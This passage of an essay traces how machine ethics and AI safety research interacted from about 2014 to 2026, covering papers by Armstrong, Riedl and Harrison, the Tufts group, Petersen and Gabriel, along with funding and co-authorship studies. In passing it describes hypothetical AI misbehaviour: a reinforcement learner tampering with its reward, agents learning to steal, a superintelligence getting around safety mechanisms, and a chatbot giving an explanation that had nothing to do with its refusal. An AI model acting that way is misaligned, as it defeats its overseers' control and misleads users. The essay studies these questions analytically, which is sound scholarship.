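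They answered critics in both fields. Bostrom had argued that a reinforcement learner would tamper with its own reward signal. They replied that this applies to a machine that tries to maximise the signal it receives, but not to one that knows its reward function and uses it to judge its plans. They argued that Bringsjord's logic-based systems could neither learn new rules nor act sensibly when unsure, because engineers had to encode every rule in advance. They also listed the "singularity" as an open problem that reinforcement learning might make precise enough to study.

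Both fields kept using the example, but mostly separately. On the safety forum, a commenter in *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* described much the same fix as the Brown group's, which was to build the uncertainty into a single fixed goal. Machine ethicists took up the POMDP version, and Knoks and Slavkovik used it in 2026 as one of three test cases for their theory of moral agents. Researchers at Uber, as VentureBeat reported, addressed the problem of numbers in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They cited the Brown paper and designed algorithms that balance moral theories whose scales nobody can compare. They also thanked Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on existential risk, for his comments.

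Armstrong stayed in AI safety. In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI risk research, he discussed how a machine might sensibly extend a concept to situations unlike those it learned from. Abel later joined DeepMind.

### Teaching machines with stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology spoke at the same 2016 workshop. Riedl had built a system called Scheherazade that collects simple stories from people online and works out which events normally happen and in what order. Their paper *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* builds on this with Quixote, a system that trains an agent by rewarding it for acting as the main character of such a story would and punishing it for departing from the plot.

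Suppose a robot has to collect a prescription. In this invented example, it earns 10 points for the medicine and loses 1 for each minute it takes. Stealing the medicine takes one minute and scores 9, while queueing for eight minutes scores 2. If the robot also earns 3 points for each event that fits the stories (queueing, handing over the prescription and paying) and loses 3 for theft, queueing scores 11 and stealing scores 6, so the robot queues. But if the queue takes more than 13 minutes, stealing scores higher again. When a value is represented as a reward, a large enough reward for something else can always outweigh it, as in Rossi's Pac-Man experiment.

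Riedl told Vice that nobody has a "user manual for human culture", but that stories show many examples of good and bad behaviour. In WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, Harrison said that teaching a machine values would take a great many demonstrations, whereas stories are plentiful. Both points are fair, but stories are plentiful partly because people enjoy reading about adultery, revenge and heroes who break the rules, and Cervantes's Don Quixote gets into trouble by imitating the books he has read. Scheherazade avoids this problem by collecting plain accounts of everyday events from people. Those accounts teach a robot something closer to etiquette than ethics, such as how people usually behave in a pharmacy.

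Riedl and Harrison wrote for safety researchers. They defined value alignment as a property of agents that can pursue only goals beneficial to humans, and said that it should keep an AGI from harming people. They called the work in their paper preliminary, but Riedl went further in a statement quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016), saying that story comprehension could "eliminate psychotic-appearing behavior". A post on the safety forum linked to the paper and reproduced a comment by Riedl. Harrison moved to the University of Kentucky, whose research pages list 57 citations for the paper.

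### What a machine cannot learn by watching

A year later, at AAAI's 2017 workshop, three Tufts University researchers who worked on robots for social settings replied to both Russell and the Brown group. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alone cannot teach ethics to a machine. They knew both literatures. Eight of their 41 references are to Armstrong, Bostrom, Russell, MIRI staff and other writers on AI safety, a much larger share than in the texts by Müller, Cave and Winfield.

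Some of their objections resemble Vallor's. People judge an action by its intention, its reasons, the norms it follows and what the agent would have done otherwise, and behaviour does not always show these. For example, one person who sees a patient in pain may call a nurse while another holds the patient's hand, though both follow the same norm.

Their other objections are technical. In an example called ShopWorld, an agent can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth $60 to the agent, and the penalty for getting caught is 100. Buying therefore yields 30, and stealing yields 60 − 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught. If *p* is below 0.3, an ordinary reinforcement learner learns to steal, and a machine that learns by watching it will steal too.

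The strongest objection applies even if everyone the machine watches behaves well. Suppose a nurse alternates arms when giving a daily injection, and a robot sees the patient each morning but keeps no record of the day before. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward for each action in each situation. Every morning looks the same to the robot, so whatever rewards it infers, some fixed choice will maximise them. Whether it always chooses the left arm or chooses at random, it will be wrong half the time on average. Arnold and colleagues proved this for a small abstract example with three situations. Many real norms, including those about promises, turn-taking and consent, depend on the past in this way.

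In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (2018), Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz tested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a care robot that should give care only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each step, the patient had a 10% chance of consenting and a 10% chance of withdrawing consent, and otherwise gave no signal. In each of 500 trials, the IRL robot watched 30 correct demonstrations and then did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps.

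The test is less damaging to IRL than it looks. The robot could see whether it had given care at the previous step, so it needed no other memory to obey a new signal and otherwise repeat its last action. The failure more likely happened because the researchers' version of IRL rewarded situations rather than actions. Signals arrive at random whatever the robot does, so with such rewards the same action is best at every step. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time. The 2017 proof avoids this problem because nothing in its example records what happened before.

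Kasenberg and colleagues expected critics to say that designers could add the missing information to what the robot sees. They answered that designers cannot know which facts a norm will depend on before they know the norm, and that a robot that stored its whole history would never meet the same situation twice and so could not generalise. The second answer is weaker now, because language models take long histories as input and still generalise from them. The first still applies to any robot that can notice only a limited set of things.

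The Tufts group instead proposed a hybrid in which engineers write norms in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". The machine then maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy those norms. In a demonstration on a nine-square grid, the agent could reach two goals. The easier one was forbidden, so it learned to go to the other. A larger reward cannot outweigh a norm of this kind, though it could outweigh the points in the prescription example.

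The Brown group had complained that rule-based systems cannot learn, and Arnold and colleagues replied that a machine could infer norms from behaviour or from instructions in ordinary language. Their own program did this only in part. On a 4 × 4 grid, it inferred norms from an agent pursuing random rewards, and following those norms often earned nearly as much reward as the agent did. They did not show that the program could learn the consent norm, though they thought it could in principle, after a long search through the possible formulas.

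In this exchange, each group answered an argument from the other. Some later researchers treated the two literatures as one. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020) cites the Tufts paper alongside one by Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI for the value alignment problem. *HAVA*, by Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, cites the Tufts paper and Rossi and Mattei for the view that combining written and learned norms is the most promising approach, and proposes a way to combine them.

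### Petersen's case that a superintelligence would be ethical

Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, argued in *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) that a superintelligent machine might become ethical by itself. He took his premises from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and described himself as playing devil's advocate. The chapter appeared in *Robot Ethics 2.0* the next year.

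Petersen used Bostrom's example of a machine that turns everything, people included, into paperclips. He pointed out that "maximise paperclips" is a very vague instruction. It is unclear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and people. Nobody can settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.

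It seems impossible for a machine to learn that one final goal is better than another, because it would need a standard to compare them, and that standard would then be its real final goal. Petersen answered that the standard is coherence, meaning that the machine's beliefs and aims fit together. He argued that coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

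He then argued that coherence leads to ethics:

- **The machine's own future.** Petersen borrowed from other philosophers the case of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a Tuesday operation without proper anaesthetic to save money, knowing that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel. She is at war with herself, and a coherent agent would avoid this by keeping its goals in line with those of its future selves.
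- **Its successors.** Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a descendant. It must treat them alike.
- **Its makers.** The machine is itself a successor of the people who designed it, so it should interpret its goal in the light of theirs. They wanted paperclips that people could use.
- **Everyone else.** The designers' goals are not sharply separate from other people's either. The machine has to find a policy that fits everyone's goals together, and Petersen thought that doing this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

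The argument fails at the third step. Bostrom argues that a machine has reason to keep its goals stable because its future self will then carry out what it wants now. This gives the machine a reason to control its successors but not to obey its predecessors, who can no longer do anything for its present goals. Petersen's own example of a change for the better is Ebenezer Scrooge, who improves by abandoning what his earlier self wanted.

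The last step is also doubtful. I can care much more about my goals than a stranger's even if there is no sharp line between them, just as Everest is taller than Primrose Hill even though there is no sharp line between a hill and a mountain. And if the machine weighed the goals of all creatures, the most coherent result might not be one people would like, because humans are a small minority of the animals on Earth.

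Petersen saw some of these limits. He accepted that his argument would not apply to a machine with a simple goal, such as a clip specified down to its alloy and dimensions, and that "we would still be in serious trouble". He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. If the six steps in his summary were independent, he would have to be about 82% sure of each to reach that figure (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). That seems generous for the last step, that the machine will respect its designers' goals as well as its own.

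Bostrom had already accepted part of Petersen's conclusion. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit. He thought much would depend on its designers, and he did not infer that it would act on its moral conclusions. Petersen needed that stronger claim, which coherence alone does not establish.

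### Gabriel and Hadfield-Menell

The philosopher Iason Gabriel drew on both fields in his 2020 paper, which distinguished between aligning AI with instructions, preferences, interests and values. He took his definition of the aim from Russell's *Human Compatible*, and his reason for urgency from *Artificial Morality*, the 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach. He split the problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine, and a normative part, which values to encode. Railton had doubted this division, and Yudkowsky had relied on it. Gabriel thought the parts were connected, because a technical method can make some moral theories easier to build in than others. Reinforcement learning, for example, suits theories that judge actions by the sum of their good outcomes.

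He thought the normative task was to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, which did not require discovering the true moral theory. This addresses one of the machine ethicists' worries, that a designer would impose a single theory on everybody. It is less helpful for a care robot, which must act even where people have not agreed on a principle.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had developed the off-switch game with Russell, turned to law and economics to address the same gap. In 2019 he and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compared alignment with incomplete contracts. No contract covers every situation. An agreement to clean a house does not mention the owner's cat, but a cleaner who harmed the cat could not claim that the contract allowed this, because law and custom supply what the contract omits. A reward function also omits almost everything, and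 a machine has no customs to supply the rest unless it learns them. On this view, the norms that the Tufts group wanted to write down make it safe to give a short instruction.

Gabriel is the clearest case of someone who made a career between the two fields. He has remained at Google DeepMind, where he was lead author on a long 2024 report about the ethics of AI assistants, a subject the last Hastings workshop had used as a case study. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT.

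### What these researchers had in common

Only Armstrong and Hadfield-Menell, who worked in AI safety, depended on either field for a career when they wrote these papers. The Brown, Georgia Tech and Tufts researchers belonged to computing departments that valued work on reinforcement learning or robots regardless of its moral content. Petersen taught philosophy and Gabriel worked for a company. The others could therefore risk writing a paper that nobody in either field had asked for.

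These researchers also shared a technical language. Armstrong, the Brown group, Riedl and Harrison, and the Tufts group all wrote about agents that maximise a reward or a utility, so they could find one another's mistakes. Petersen and Gabriel wrote no code, but both discussed reinforcement learning in enough detail for engineers to argue with them. Safety researchers did not share this language with the Andersons, who wrote about duties, or with Bringsjord, who used logic.

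FLI's money contributed little to this work. No one who wrote these papers was among the 37 lead recipients of its 2015 grants, although Hadfield-Menell's supervisor, Russell, was. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the Tufts work, and the National Science Foundation later contributed. Those funders wanted robots that behave acceptably around people, and the researchers made the link to AI safety through their own reading.

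Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, wrote with Hadfield, a lawyer, but the other papers came from single authors or from teams within one institution. No machine ethicist wrote any of them with a safety researcher, so none counts here as a joint paper. The Tufts group went on to study conflicting norms in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018).

The use of reinforcement learning did grow within machine ethics. A 2024 review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, called it "a trendy and growing research field". Researchers in this area have borrowed AI safety's methods more than its worries about very capable machines. At Delft, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on demonstrations of several social norms and let it ask which to favour when they conflicted. They presented this as a step towards closing the gap between reward learning and machine ethics. The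 Brown group had combined the two in one model six years earlier.

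## Why the contacts led to little joint research

By 2020, machine ethicists and AI safety researchers had attended the same conferences, sat on the same committees and won grants from the same donors. These contacts led to only one clear case of a joint paper, a 2024 paper on social choice by Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and others.

| Case | Aim | Money and length | From machine ethics | From AI safety | Joint papers | What is left |
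|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico conference and FLI grants | Start research on beneficial AI | About $7 million; three days, then grants of up to three years | Wallach; four funded projects | Bostrom, Russell, MIRI and others with grants | 0 | Research within each field |
| Duke project | Give AI moral judgement | $200,000 from FLI | Conitzer's team | Nobody at first; Freedman joined Russell's group in 2019 | 1 | Work on social choice for chatbots |
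| Rossi's project | Put ethical limits on preferences | $275,000 from FLI | Rossi's team | Nobody | 0 | Follow-up papers by her colleagues |
| Hastings workshops | Bring the fields together | $180,000; three two-day meetings | Wallach, Vallor, Allen, Arkin, Bringsjord | Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Critch, Soares | 0 | Personal contacts, a draft report |
| Asilomar conference | Agree on principles | A few days in 2017 | Seven people | Bostrom, Omohundro, Russell, five people from MIRI | 0 | 23 principles |
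| *Ethically Aligned Design* | Advise engineers and governments | Volunteers, 2016 to 2019 | Rossi, Wallach, Winfield | Bourgon, Mallah, Christiano, Yampolskiy | 0 | A book and a series of standards |
| Academic conferences and edited books | Present research | Separate events, 2014 to 2020 | Wallach, Vallor, Winfield | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Russell | 0 | The AIES conference |

The contacts led to little joint research partly because few people tried to connect the two fields. Only the Hastings organisers set out to do so. Everywhere else, a connection would have been a by-product.

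### How separate the fields are now

The best measurements of the gap cover a later period and a much broader kind of ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

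Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers by keyword. They counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety terms, such as "corrigibility", and as pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two. They labelled authors in a similar way and analysed the 4,564 who had written at least two of the papers.

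Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only about half would have if the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had picked partners at random, so the gap is real. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own field. These percentages imply 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the fields, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. The figures match exactly if every author belongs to one side or the other, but 51% of the authors they analysed were mixed. The 83.1% figure probably either leaves them out or assigns them to a side.

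Roytburg and Miller stress that the links between the fields are fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between them. But when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in any field have many co-authors.

Ethics authors are also only loosely connected to one another. Chains of up to five links join 15.0% of the possible pairs of ethics authors. They join 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

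This evidence is only indirect for machine ethics. "Machine ethics" is one of the 102 ethics terms, and most of the others concern subjects such as fairness, privacy, misinformation and jobs. The data start in 2020 and leave out journals, where some of the main work in machine ethics appeared. The labels can also be arbitrary. "Meaningful human control", the subject of Heather Roff's FLI grant, counts as ethics, while "shutdown problem" counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller's examples of ethics research on accountability include a paper that Stuart Russell co-wrote.

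For *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues searched eight databases and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They searched for seven names for the field, but not for "value alignment". They left out "Friendly AI" because they considered it theoretical, and credited the term to Roman Yampolskiy, although it was Yudkowsky's name for his own project. The only well-known safety researcher on their list is Stuart Armstrong, for his cake-or-death paper.

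### The disagreement about AGI

The two groups disagreed about AGI, which gave some safety researchers a reason not to collaborate. According to Wallach's report on the Hastings workshops, they argued that a superintelligence could get around any safety mechanism that stood between it and its goals, so the only protection would be to give it the right goals. On this view, teaching ethics to present-day systems would contribute little. Some participants who doubted that AGI was coming complained that talk of it frightened the public and could cause AI research to lose support.

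Wallach also replied to the safety researchers that nobody knows what a superintelligence will be like, and that it will probably grow out of whatever methods solve nearer-term problems. For example, if engineers cannot explain how deep learning systems reach their conclusions, people may refuse to use them for critical decisions, and more advanced systems may then rely on a different technology.

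This explanation accounts well for who was invited. FLI built its 2015 and 2019 conferences around AGI, and few machine ethicists attended either. It is less convincing for the people who did meet. Conitzer was not worried about rogue AI, yet his project led to the one joint paper, and even the sceptics at one Hastings workshop agreed to take superintelligence seriously.

Russell and Vallor wrote the two sides of the Hastings dispute, but their views on how soon advanced AI would arrive were also closer than the dispute suggests. Russell wrote that predictions of imminent superhuman AI were "almost certainly wrong" because several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. Vallor expected most AI systems to remain single-purpose for another decade or two.

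General-purpose chatbots overtook Vallor's forecast within a few years, which should have brought the two groups closer if doubts about AGI had been the main obstacle. Instead, the complaint that machine ethicists had made in 2018 became a standard objection in the wider field of AI ethics. The objection, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", is that worrying about extinction diverts money and talent from people whom AI is already harming. This suggests that the disagreement was about priorities at least as much as forecasts, which would explain why more capable machines did not end it.

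### Moral reasoners and controllable optimisers

Machine ethicists wanted machines that take ethical considerations into account, and safety researchers wanted machines that pursue people's goals and accept correction. The 2020 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues shows how this difference kept the literatures separate. It included a system only if it was "explicitly sensitive to ethical variables". A robot that only tries to work out what its owner wants does not clearly meet this condition, and the survey lists no paper by Russell's group.

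In a later review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik included a paper by Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and others from the Berkeley group about a robot chef that learns to cook meals its owner will like. The reviewers remarked that examples like this seemed to be more about learning preferences than about anything with particular ethical force. Vallor had made much the same objection at the Hastings workshops six years earlier.

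The IEEE committees wrote about norms and correctable systems without using each other's work, which also supports this explanation. The Asilomar principles don't settle the matter, because FLI's wording allows both kinds of machine.

However, not all machine ethicists wanted machines that reason about ethics. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a reply to two critics of the field, describes machine ethicists as agreeing only that the research is useful and worthwhile. Some wanted implicit ethical agents, which are safe by design, while others wanted explicit or full ones. Anyone content with implicit agents had little reason to object to a value-aligned machine that does not reason about ethics.

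Different aims can also be a good reason to work together, as Vallor had suggested. In one obvious joint experiment, the two sides could have given the same care-home tasks to a robot that learns preferences and a robot that follows duties, then compared their mistakes in situations new to both. They did not need to agree about ethics to do this.

### Money for meetings and money for a centre

FLI's $180,000 for the Hastings workshops paid for at most 75 places, or about $2,400 each. By Open Philanthropy's estimate of what a graduate student costs, the same sum would have funded one student's work on a joint project for less than three years.

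FLI issued its multi-year research grants as a series of one-year grants because of how it received the money itself. Some recipients found that this made it hard to plan research, hire people and get their universities to approve the plans. Open Philanthropy concluded that true multi-year grants would have been easier for recipients. One-year grants would be especially difficult for a project that needed to hire a philosopher and a computer scientist and give them time to learn each other's methods.

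In 2016, by comparison, Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley money to found Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. A centre can admit doctoral students, employ researchers for years and keep them working on the same subject. Critch was already a research scientist there when Wallach compiled his list of workshop participants.

The Berkeley case supports the view that long-term funding produces lasting research. It is weaker evidence that such funding connects fields, because the donors were paying for AI safety. Freedman's move from Duke to Berkeley led to the joint paper, but only five years later. The largest FLI award went to Bostrom's centre, which does not seem to have connected the fields either.

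A centre that employed both groups would have been a better test. The Cambridge centre where Stephen Cave and Adrian Weller worked came closest, and its staff wrote the 2018 paper on the risks of machine ethics. But one paper by people who did not clearly belong to either field is only weak evidence that such a centre would have produced joint research. No donor in these cases paid machine ethicists and safety researchers to work together for several years, so nobody knows whether that would have succeeded.

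### Careers that reward specialists

Wallach blamed universities for seldom rewarding interdisciplinary research. He also wrote that technology companies wanted more applied ethicists who understood AI than they could find. The few older scholars with the right knowledge could not meet the demand, which suggests that a shortage of trained people was part of the problem.

The social discomfort of stepping outside a specialism may also have discouraged joint research. Wallach told Kumar that everyone has their own projects and that it is hard to hear someone say "maybe you're being a little naïve about this". The machine ethicists thought much the same of the value alignment researchers.

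This explanation fits the lack of machine ethics students at FLI's 2019 conference. It also fits the fact that most researchers who published across the fields did not depend on either one for a job.

Career incentives can slow all interdisciplinary work, so they do not explain why machine ethicists worked with computer scientists but so rarely with safety researchers. Universities offered the same incentives when the Andersons combined philosophy with computer science and when Conitzer recruited a philosopher. Tolmeijer's team at Zürich also included ethicists and computer scientists.

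A difference in employers may explain more. MIRI was not part of a university, and an assistant professor hoping for tenure would have gained little from a paper with its staff. Even within AI safety, institutions now tend to keep to themselves. *What holds AI safety together?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers. It found that the leading AI companies were surprisingly insular, universities were the most central institutions, and a small group of people with several affiliations held the network together. It compared the field to a "trading zone" where institutions exchange knowledge and money but remain independent. One commenter objected that 200 papers was a narrow sample, chosen from what a particular community regards as its classics.

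### Attention moves to bias and transparency

Algorithmic bias and transparency became central subjects in the two years after the first Hastings workshop. According to Wallach, people then became concerned about social media and voting, and later about cyberwarfare and attacks that fool learning algorithms. New organisations such as the Partnership on AI and AI Now published long reports on bias and transparency, and the Hastings group left these subjects to them.

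This changed what people meant by AI ethics. An AI researcher looking for an ethicist in 2015 might have found someone who worked on moral reasoning in machines, but by 2020 would more likely have found someone who worked on biased hiring software. The AIES conference, with its much broader range of subjects, reflects the change.

The timing weakens this explanation, because the first workshop took place before the shift and also led to no joint research. Machine ethics did not shrink as bias research grew. Vishwanath and his co-authors found that the number of machine ethics papers using reinforcement learning rose steadily after 2020 and peaked in 2023. The Duke and Rossi projects also continued through these years without changing their subject.

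Transparency could even have encouraged joint research, because both groups needed it. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers want to explain automated decisions to the people affected, while safety researchers want to find out what a model is doing internally, and that both are responding to opaque systems. The shift in attention probably made new partnerships less likely, but it cannot explain why the existing contacts produced so few.

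### The rise of deep learning

Vallor noted that teams building moral decision-making into machines usually relied on logic, decision trees and explicit rules. Most AI researchers were moving towards machine learning and had moved away from philosophy. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced AI's references to other fields since 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, whereas modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science.

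Safety researchers adapted sooner. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out five problems for machine learning researchers: harmful side effects, tampering with rewards, supervising systems when human attention is scarce, exploring safely, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. None requires a moral theory, so an engineer could start on one without reading Moor or the Andersons.

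Nearly all the people who crossed between the fields wrote about agents that maximise rewards, which supports this explanation. Conitzer's and Rossi's projects count against it, because both used machine learning but neither included a safety researcher. Also, not all safety researchers were working on deep learning in 2015, when MIRI was concentrating on mathematical questions.

Machine ethicists eventually took up safety researchers' methods. Vishwanath and his co-authors say in one place that they reviewed 62 papers and in another that they reviewed 48, but either is more than the handful that existed in 2017. Many of the papers add ethics as an extra reward, and others treat it as a limit on what the system may do. Most do not follow a specific moral theory, and the reviewers warned against "anecdotal ethics" and asked for closer ties to moral philosophy. Machine ethics now shared a technical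 language with AI safety, but it used less of the philosophy that it could have offered safety researchers.

They also thought some test cases were hard to distinguish from ordinary safety research. A program that keeps a robot out of certain squares on a grid works the same way whether the squares are dangerous or immoral to enter. They advised machine ethicists to accept that existing methods for learning under constraints could achieve a lot, and to focus on how to represent ethics in those constraints. Safety researchers could supply the methods and machine ethicists the ethical content, roughly as Vallor had proposed.

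### Events built to produce agreement

Several meetings produced documents, which people can agree on without doing research together. FLI's 90% rule at Asilomar favoured wording that both groups could accept, and the IEEE's separate chapters let the volunteers finish their book without resolving their differences.

The Hastings workshops are the best evidence for this explanation. The congress on governance replaced the promised joint research. It appealed to almost all the participants, including the lawyers and diplomats, while an experiment on moral reasoning would have interested only some of them.

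The focus on consensus at some events explains part of the lack of joint research, but not the general pattern. The FLI grants paid for research, and contributors to the conferences and edited books wrote individual papers, yet neither led directly to joint work. Documents may also have been a more realistic product for these events, since twenty-five people can write recommendations in two days but cannot design a learning algorithm.

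### The case that the meetings worked

Wallach judged the workshops less by joint papers than by what the participants went on to do. Rossi, for example, helped found the Partnership on AI and joined the European Commission's expert group on AI. The diplomat Anja Kaspersen moved in the same period from the World Economic Forum to the Red Cross and then to the United Nations, where she worked on disarmament. She credited the workshops with shaping her thinking.

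Wallach's most concrete example is an initiative on children and AI. At the third workshop, the participants spent a long time working out guidelines for AI that affects children. Wallach wrote that this helped inspire Erica Kochi of UNICEF to start the initiative with Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum, who had attended the first workshop. But the initiative came from the policy side of the meetings and did not require technical work on value alignment or machine ethics.

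FLI's open letter also helped prompt an official at the National Science Foundation, which had once funded the Andersons, to contact Russell. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell then argued for language similar to the letter's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. This brought safety researchers' concerns into ordinary government funding, where academics in many fields could see them.

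By 2024, machine ethicists were using the safety researchers' term "value alignment" as one of the names for their own field. For their review that year, Vishwanath and his co-authors searched for the seven names that Tolmeijer's team had used four years earlier, and added "value alignment". They explained that researchers used these terms interchangeably for putting ethical theories into machines. They also named Armstrong's 2015 paper, written by a safety researcher, as an early work on their subject.

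This is good evidence of influence, but the influence ran mostly in one direction. Roytburg and Miller still put "machine ethics" on the ethics list and "value misalignment" on the safety list. A shared term can also hide a disagreement, as "human values" did at Asilomar. Vishwanath and his co-authors themselves wrote that machine ethics was "not very precisely positioned" relative to AI alignment.

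### What researchers proposed instead

Tolmeijer and colleagues recommended balanced cooperation between philosophers and computer scientists. They thought philosophers working alone tend to produce theories too abstract to build, and computer scientists working alone may build a faulty version of a theory. This also applies to safety researchers, since Russell left the Hastings workshops with a longer list of problems in adding up people's preferences.

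Wallach proposed interdisciplinary training and research centres, and he wanted donors to support as many approaches as possible to making computers sensitive to human values. These measures would have addressed both the shortage of people and the short grants. But donors have their own priorities, and Open Philanthropy, which wanted AI safety to grow, had no particular reason to pay for machine ethics.

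Roytburg and Miller made three proposals in 2025 for the wider divide between safety and ethics:

- **Shared tests.** Safety researchers usually attack a model to provoke dangerous behaviour, while ethics researchers audit it for bias. A common test could require a model to resist attacks and treat groups of people fairly at the same time.
- **Joint venues.** Conferences could run workshops that require technical and social researchers to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields.
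- **Exchanged methods.** Safety researchers' tools for looking inside models could improve audits for bias. Ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in design could help safety researchers decide which human values a system should follow.

The requirement to write together is the most useful addition, because attending the same meetings in Puerto Rico, at Asilomar and at the Hastings Center had not been enough to produce much joint research. It could also lead researchers to team up only to meet the requirement, much as Open Philanthropy suspected that some FLI proposals relabelled existing work. A shared test would be harder to fake, since both groups would have to accept the result. Machine ethicists could start with their own field, where Vishwanath and his co-authors found that few teams used the same test cases and most compared an ethical system only with one that had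 no ethics.

### Whether research on chatbots draws on machine ethics

Developers of chatbots now face many of the problems that machine ethicists began with. A chatbot must decide when to refuse a request, how to treat people who are not its user, and what to do when two principles conflict. Some researchers have reached these questions through machine ethics, including the Duke group, which worked on social choice and received a grant from OpenAI.

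Otherwise, the field seems largely to have started afresh. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety from Bostrom and Yudkowsky through *Concrete Problems* to current research on controlling and interpreting models, and AI ethics from critical theory, the social study of technology and applied ethics. They don't include machine ethics in either history, and their 58 references include nothing by Moor, Allen, Wallach or the Andersons. This is only one paper, but its purpose was to describe how the two communities developed, and a third of the papers in its sample came from conferences on language processing.

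Safety researchers have also taken up questions close to machine ethics without working with machine ethicists. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues published a test that measures how much ethical behaviour an agent gives up to earn rewards. Vishwanath and his co-authors included it in their review as a contribution to machine ethics. The trade-off it measures resembles the one in the Pac-Man experiment, but a different group developed the test.

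The methods of machine ethics and AI safety have converged, even where their literatures have not. A company that trains a chatbot on people's comparisons of its answers is using what Allen, Smit and Wallach in 2005 called a bottom-up approach. Adding written principles makes the approach a hybrid. The old objections still apply. Somebody has to choose whose comparisons count, and a user who asks why the chatbot refused a request may get a fluent explanation that had nothing to do with the refusal.

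Some machine ethicists still work on small test problems rather than chatbots. Knoks and Slavkovik tested their 2026 theory on the cake or death problem and the Pac-Man agent, small worlds in which a researcher can list every action and reward. A chatbot has no such list, so their theory would need considerable work before a company could apply it to one.
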